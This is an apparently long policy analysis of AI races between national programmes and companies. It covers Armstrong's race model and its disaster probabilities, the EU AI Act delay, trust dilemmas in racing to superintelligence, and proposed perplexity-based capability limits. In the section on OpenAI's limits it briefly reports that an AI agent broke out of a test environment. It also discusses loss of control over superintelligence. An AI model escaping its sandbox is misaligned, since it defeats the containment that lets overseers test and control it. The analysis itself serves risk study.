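A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

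#### Two teams

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's ability, including its own. If they choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between succeeding itself (s) and watching the other team succeed (s × (1 − e)). But the team also runs an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the half of cases it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

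se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If this is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Both teams would do better if they agreed to complete safety, which would give each an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 at a safety level of 0.5. But if one team kept to the agreement, the other could secretly lower its safety to about 0.82, win two-thirds of the time and raise its average payoff to 0.54. The honest team's payoff would fall to 0.33. Because the honest team would lose much more than the cheater would gain, neither team is likely to rely on the agreement unless it can check what the other is doing.

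#### What more information and more teams do

If both abilities are public, the stronger team can work out how careful it can afford to be. Call its lead Δ. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ, which would also be its average payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ/e

The leader can therefore be completely safe once its lead is at least e, but has to give up some safety when the other team is close. If each team knows only its own ability, stronger teams take more care, because they are more likely to win without taking risks.

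The formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

The direction of each effect is informative, but these numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real developers. Less enmity reduces the danger, and so does a higher µ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is never greater when teams know nobody's ability, including their own, than when they know more. More teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own ability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is then more likely to include a strong team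 that can win without taking risks.

### Which assumptions fit a state that is far behind

All the teams in this model draw their ability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to lead as anyone else. That isn't true of most national programmes. Suppose everyone knows that three teams have abilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead of the second team, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Removing the weakest team wouldn't change this, but if that team improved to 0.8, the lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent.

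On this account, a programme adds to the danger when it gets close to the leaders, or when the leaders wrongly believe it has. A government that calls a modest model "world-class" to please its voters could therefore do some harm. But the leaders can benchmark published models themselves, so the effect is probably small for those models and larger for secret ones.

Pooling national programmes has mixed effects on a race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and a joint laboratory of ten countries adds one competitor instead of ten. But that laboratory is much more likely to get near the frontier than any of its members would be alone.

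Britain would presumably mind an American success less than a Chinese one, but the model assumes that every team has the same enmity, e, towards every other. Losing is also less final for a state that can buy or download the winner's technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies whether developers' promises to share extreme profits could make a race safer, adds that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every competitor. A worldwide loss of control over AI might affect them all equally, but a failed hospital system would mainly hurt the country that installed it.

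A state far behind in an AI race can still cause harm without winning, which the race model leaves out. Its developers might publish a dangerous AI model years after the leaders built a better one, and its generals might connect an unreliable one to weapons.

### From Hogarth's prediction to military policy

In 2018 Hogarth predicted that "AI nationalism" would include an arms race between leading countries and protection for their companies. He thought this race could speed up AI development, but he called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that countries would later cooperate to treat AI as a global public good. In 2023 the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

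Governments have since acted more as he predicted than as he hoped. Bego describes a contest that is spreading from two powers to many and becoming more military. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. In 2018 Google limited its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the military's use of AI, after its employees protested. By 2026 several large American technology companies were openly taking part.

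Bego expects close ties between governments and AI companies to put both under pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. She also thinks that governments will find it harder to regulate companies they regard as important to national prestige, or to let them fail. She acknowledges that these expectations are speculative. She sets aside artificial general intelligence, so her paper doesn't cover the winner-takes-all race that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. She distinguishes a race to the frontier from races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, where smaller countries have better prospects. A government can cut corners in those races too, but the harm is more likely to stay within its borders.

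*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes the same pressure as a set of feedback loops. Clancy works at a University of Maryland intelligence laboratory and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. In their diagram, as a country uses more AI, it runs short of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. It invests to relieve these shortages, and its use of AI grows until it reaches the next limit. An arms race may begin once governments base their decisions on how their AI power compares with an adversary's. Each side then has a reason to attack the other's inputs as well as expand its own. The paper cites the Iranian drone attacks on data centres as an example.

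The diagram is weak evidence that sovereign AI causes races, because Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and lead to strategic competition. They also haven't yet turned the diagram into a simulation, so it can't show how strong each loop is.

Their proposed measures are more useful. National power counts all the computing and frontier models a country has, while sovereignty is the share that comes from domestic sources. A country with one unit of domestic computing and four units of foreign computing has a power of five and a sovereignty of 20 per cent. If it gave up three foreign units, its sovereignty would rise to 50 per cent while its power fell to two. A government could therefore become more sovereign without threatening anyone. A government that aims to match a rival's total is pursuing power, even if it calls its goal sovereignty.

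### Whether governments loosened rules to keep up

Officials rarely say they are sacrificing safety to win a race, so the best available evidence is the reasons they give for particular decisions. The most cited case is the European Union's delay to parts of its AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Its main practical reason was that companies needed technical standards in order to comply, and those standards weren't ready. It also wanted to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive.

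Fear of falling behind had influenced the Act even earlier. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was about to regulate AI models more strictly than its competitors did, although it was far behind the Americans and Chinese. France had a promising developer, Mistral, to protect. In July 2025 Mistral, Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause to the Act, partly so that Europe could develop AI champions. This is the kind of pressure that Bego describes, but the companies may not have caused the delay, since the late standards would have been a problem anyway.

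The delay also affected how organisations use AI much more than how developers train it. The Commission left in place the duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the earlier estimates, national models from Falcon 180B to A.X K2 all fell below that threshold. Europe postponed some scrutiny, partly for competitive reasons, but still required safeguards from its developers if they built frontier models.

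Japan gave the reason more openly. The government's summary of its proposed 2025 AI law listed the country's slow development and use of AI among the grounds for the law. The law promotes AI and has no penalties for developers. Japan chose this light regulation to catch up, but the law did not replace stricter rules.

Public funding often comes with talk of a race and no change to safety rules. When Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced €200 billion for AI in February 2025, she rejected the idea that Europe was late and said the AI race was far from over. Such spending speeds up development, but it counts as racing only if it leads developers to take less care, for example by funding a model that must be released before anyone has tested it.

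The clearest example of trading safety for speed comes from a producer state's armed forces. The Pentagon argues in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Bego cites for its aim of an "AI-first" military, that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. European defence companies tend to give a different reason for building military AI. Bego quotes Torsten Reil, a founder of the German company Helsing, who wants Europe to build its own systems so that it controls both the technology and how autonomous it is. That control could make a military more careful, but Reil sells the systems, and a war could change how much caution his customers want.

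### Whether more sovereign programmes make the race worse

Critics of sovereign AI argue that if each country that now depends on American or Chinese models builds its own, more developers will be able to make a dangerous mistake. They also expect agreements to be harder to reach and monitor, because ten states have 45 bilateral relationships to manage, compared with one for two states. Every government with a national developer to protect has a reason to resist rules that would slow that developer down, as France did during the negotiations over the AI Act.

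The usual answer to the concern that national programmes feed an AI race is that most are too far behind to influence the leading developers. OpenAI, for example, probably wouldn't shorten its safety tests because of a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. This argument holds only while the programmes stay behind, so a government can't consistently use it while promising to catch up.

Dependent states may speed up the race more as customers and investors than as competitors. The data centres that the United Arab Emirates promised to finance in the United States would give American companies more computing power, and governments' spending on Nvidia chips helps pay for better ones. A country that buys all its AI from an American company instead of building its own still contributes to the race, because it helps pay for that company's next model, although any one small country's contribution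 is tiny.

Supporters also argue that a country needs a stake in AI to have a say in how others develop it. Britain's experience suggests that this stake doesn't have to be a frontier model. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He could cite the AI Security Institute's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Britain's influence comes from its expertise in testing models and its upcoming G20 presidency, but it is unclear whether these will be enough to get an agreement.

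The argument that secure access removes a state's motive to race is stronger in principle. In the Armstrong model, a state that knows it can use the winner's AI on fair terms has lower enmity (e) and less reason to cut corners. But the leader's safety depends on the enmity of the team close behind it. Guaranteed access for Brazil or Canada might stop either from starting a frontier programme later, but it would hardly affect how two American companies treat each other, or how either treats a Chinese one.

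### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat its own aim

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, are also reasons not to. A state races because it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believes the same may treat the project as a threat to its survival and attack or sabotage it before it succeeds. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of what they build. If they keep control, the few people who command the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain, which would defeat the purpose of winning on democracy's behalf.

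Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers joint restraint to winning but will race if it expects its rival to. *Against racing to AGI* characterises the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and then rejects that case. The invented payoffs below show the difference between the two dilemmas.

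| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3q to the state on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is therefore better if q is above one-half. But if winning alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 3q + 1, which is always more than 3q, so the state does better by racing even if it trusts the rival to hold back. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether winning alone is better than joint restraint.

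The main reply is that one side's restraint lets its rivals get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress and called building AI too fast "reckless", but warned that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors deploy early if the advantage of coming first is great enough, however large the possible disaster. This makes sense if each expects the other to go ahead anyway, because by holding back it would lose the advantage without removing the danger.

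That reply is persuasive against holding back alone with no way to check the rival, but weaker against an agreement that both sides can verify. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a government that uses its rival's speed to justify its own may be partly responsible for that speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

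Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. International coordination is therefore likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

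A middle power can't win this race, so it gives up little by staying out. It can do more by raising q, the probability each leader assigns to the other holding back. Its experts could inspect data centres that Washington and Beijing wouldn't let each other's officials enter. The Netherlands and Japan could also require inspections as a condition of delivering chip-making equipment, although both would risk American retaliation.

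### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed

In late 2026 the leading companies began discussing limits of their own. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broadened this proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

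Perplexity comes from the probability, p, that a raw model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. Loss is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^loss

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A model that always gives the right next piece a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

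A limit on computing would miss improvements from better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing alone for this reason. But Kaplan, in Anthropic's reply of 4 December, pointed to drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss measures the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its finished model more capable. Kaplan nonetheless offered to work on shared measures.

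#### Whether the limits would reassure other states

The limits OpenAI proposes give a dependent state little to rely on. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As evidence that it is serious, OpenAI says that it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a test environment, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. A foreign government cannot independently confirm how large that disadvantage was.

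Earlier promises are a poor precedent. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Görgen complains that governments in the Global South could only watch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A leading company may sincerely fear the technology and still gain from rules that preserve its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from late November, proposes principles for legislation, which would at least move some decisions to elected governments.

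Publishing capability figures could make the race more dangerous. Pachocki accepted that his figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the Armstrong model, knowing where rivals stand can lead developers to take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The figures are probably worth publishing if an agreement follows, and less so otherwise.

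#### Whether they would shut other states out

A limit that applied only to today's leaders would help everyone else catch up. If the leading companies stopped at a limit for six months while a national programme nine months behind kept improving at their former pace, its lag would shrink to three months. At the rate METR measured, the leaders' models could then handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the programme's model could, instead of 5.7 times. This would give the state a better fallback, but it would also bring another developer close to the frontier, where danger is greatest in the Armstrong model.

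The limits would therefore have to apply to newcomers too, and newcomers may see them as a way to keep the United States ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same complaint. It recognised five nuclear powers. The other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises of help with civilian nuclear energy and eventual disarmament by the five. Many still think the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain.

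A similar bargain for AI would be fairer if states that stayed below a limit were guaranteed access to models that had safely exceeded it, and if their own inspectors helped to check the leaders. All developers would also have to use the same test text, or their scores wouldn't be comparable. A model trained mainly on Hindi would look less capable than it was if tested on American computer code. None of these terms is among the points Constantin reports, and OpenAI's post tells countries they have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems", which may make it hard to persuade them to accept limits.

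### Four tests for a programme

A government's claim that its programme is only insurance is easier to judge from its rules and budget than from its speeches.

| Test | Reassuring evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A list of services to protect and a level of performance that is good enough | A promise to overtake a named rival |
| Safety conditions | Outside testers can delay a release | Ministers fix the launch date before testing starts |
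| Openness to inspection | Other states can check the size and use of the computers | Secrecy covers the whole programme |
| Response if rivals slow down | A published commitment to slow down too | A plan to use the pause to catch up |

The aim matters because a programme meant as insurance only has to meet a fixed need. Once its fallback can diagnose faults well enough, the electricity operator needs occasional updates but has no reason to outdo anyone. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and no fixed level of capability can secure that rank because it depends on what other countries do. By this test, its programme looks more like racing, though the models it has produced so far are too small to put much pressure on the leaders.

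Safety conditions should become stricter as a programme approaches the frontier. A translation model for a canton doesn't need the same tests as a model that can attack computer networks. The testers need the power to stop a release and a budget that doesn't depend on the developer's success. A government can check whether this works by asking when the testers last delayed a release. If they never have, either the models were harmless or the testers have no real influence.

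A small programme can do best on openness to inspection. Foreign experts can already examine a fully open model such as Switzerland's Apertus and judge its abilities for themselves. A defence programme can't be that open, but its government could let a trusted third country check how many chips the programme has and whether it is using them for a large training run. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model to everyone would give it to attackers as well as inspectors.

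How a government would respond if the leaders slowed down is the hardest test to pass and probably the most revealing. If the leaders paused, a programme that existed only as insurance would become easier to run, because its models would go out of date more slowly. Its government could slow down too and spend some of the savings on safety tests or better fallbacks. A government that would instead spend more, because it had a chance to get ahead, is running a race. A government can make its promise to slow down more credible by writing the conditions for doing so into the programme's funding now and naming an outside body to decide when they have been met.
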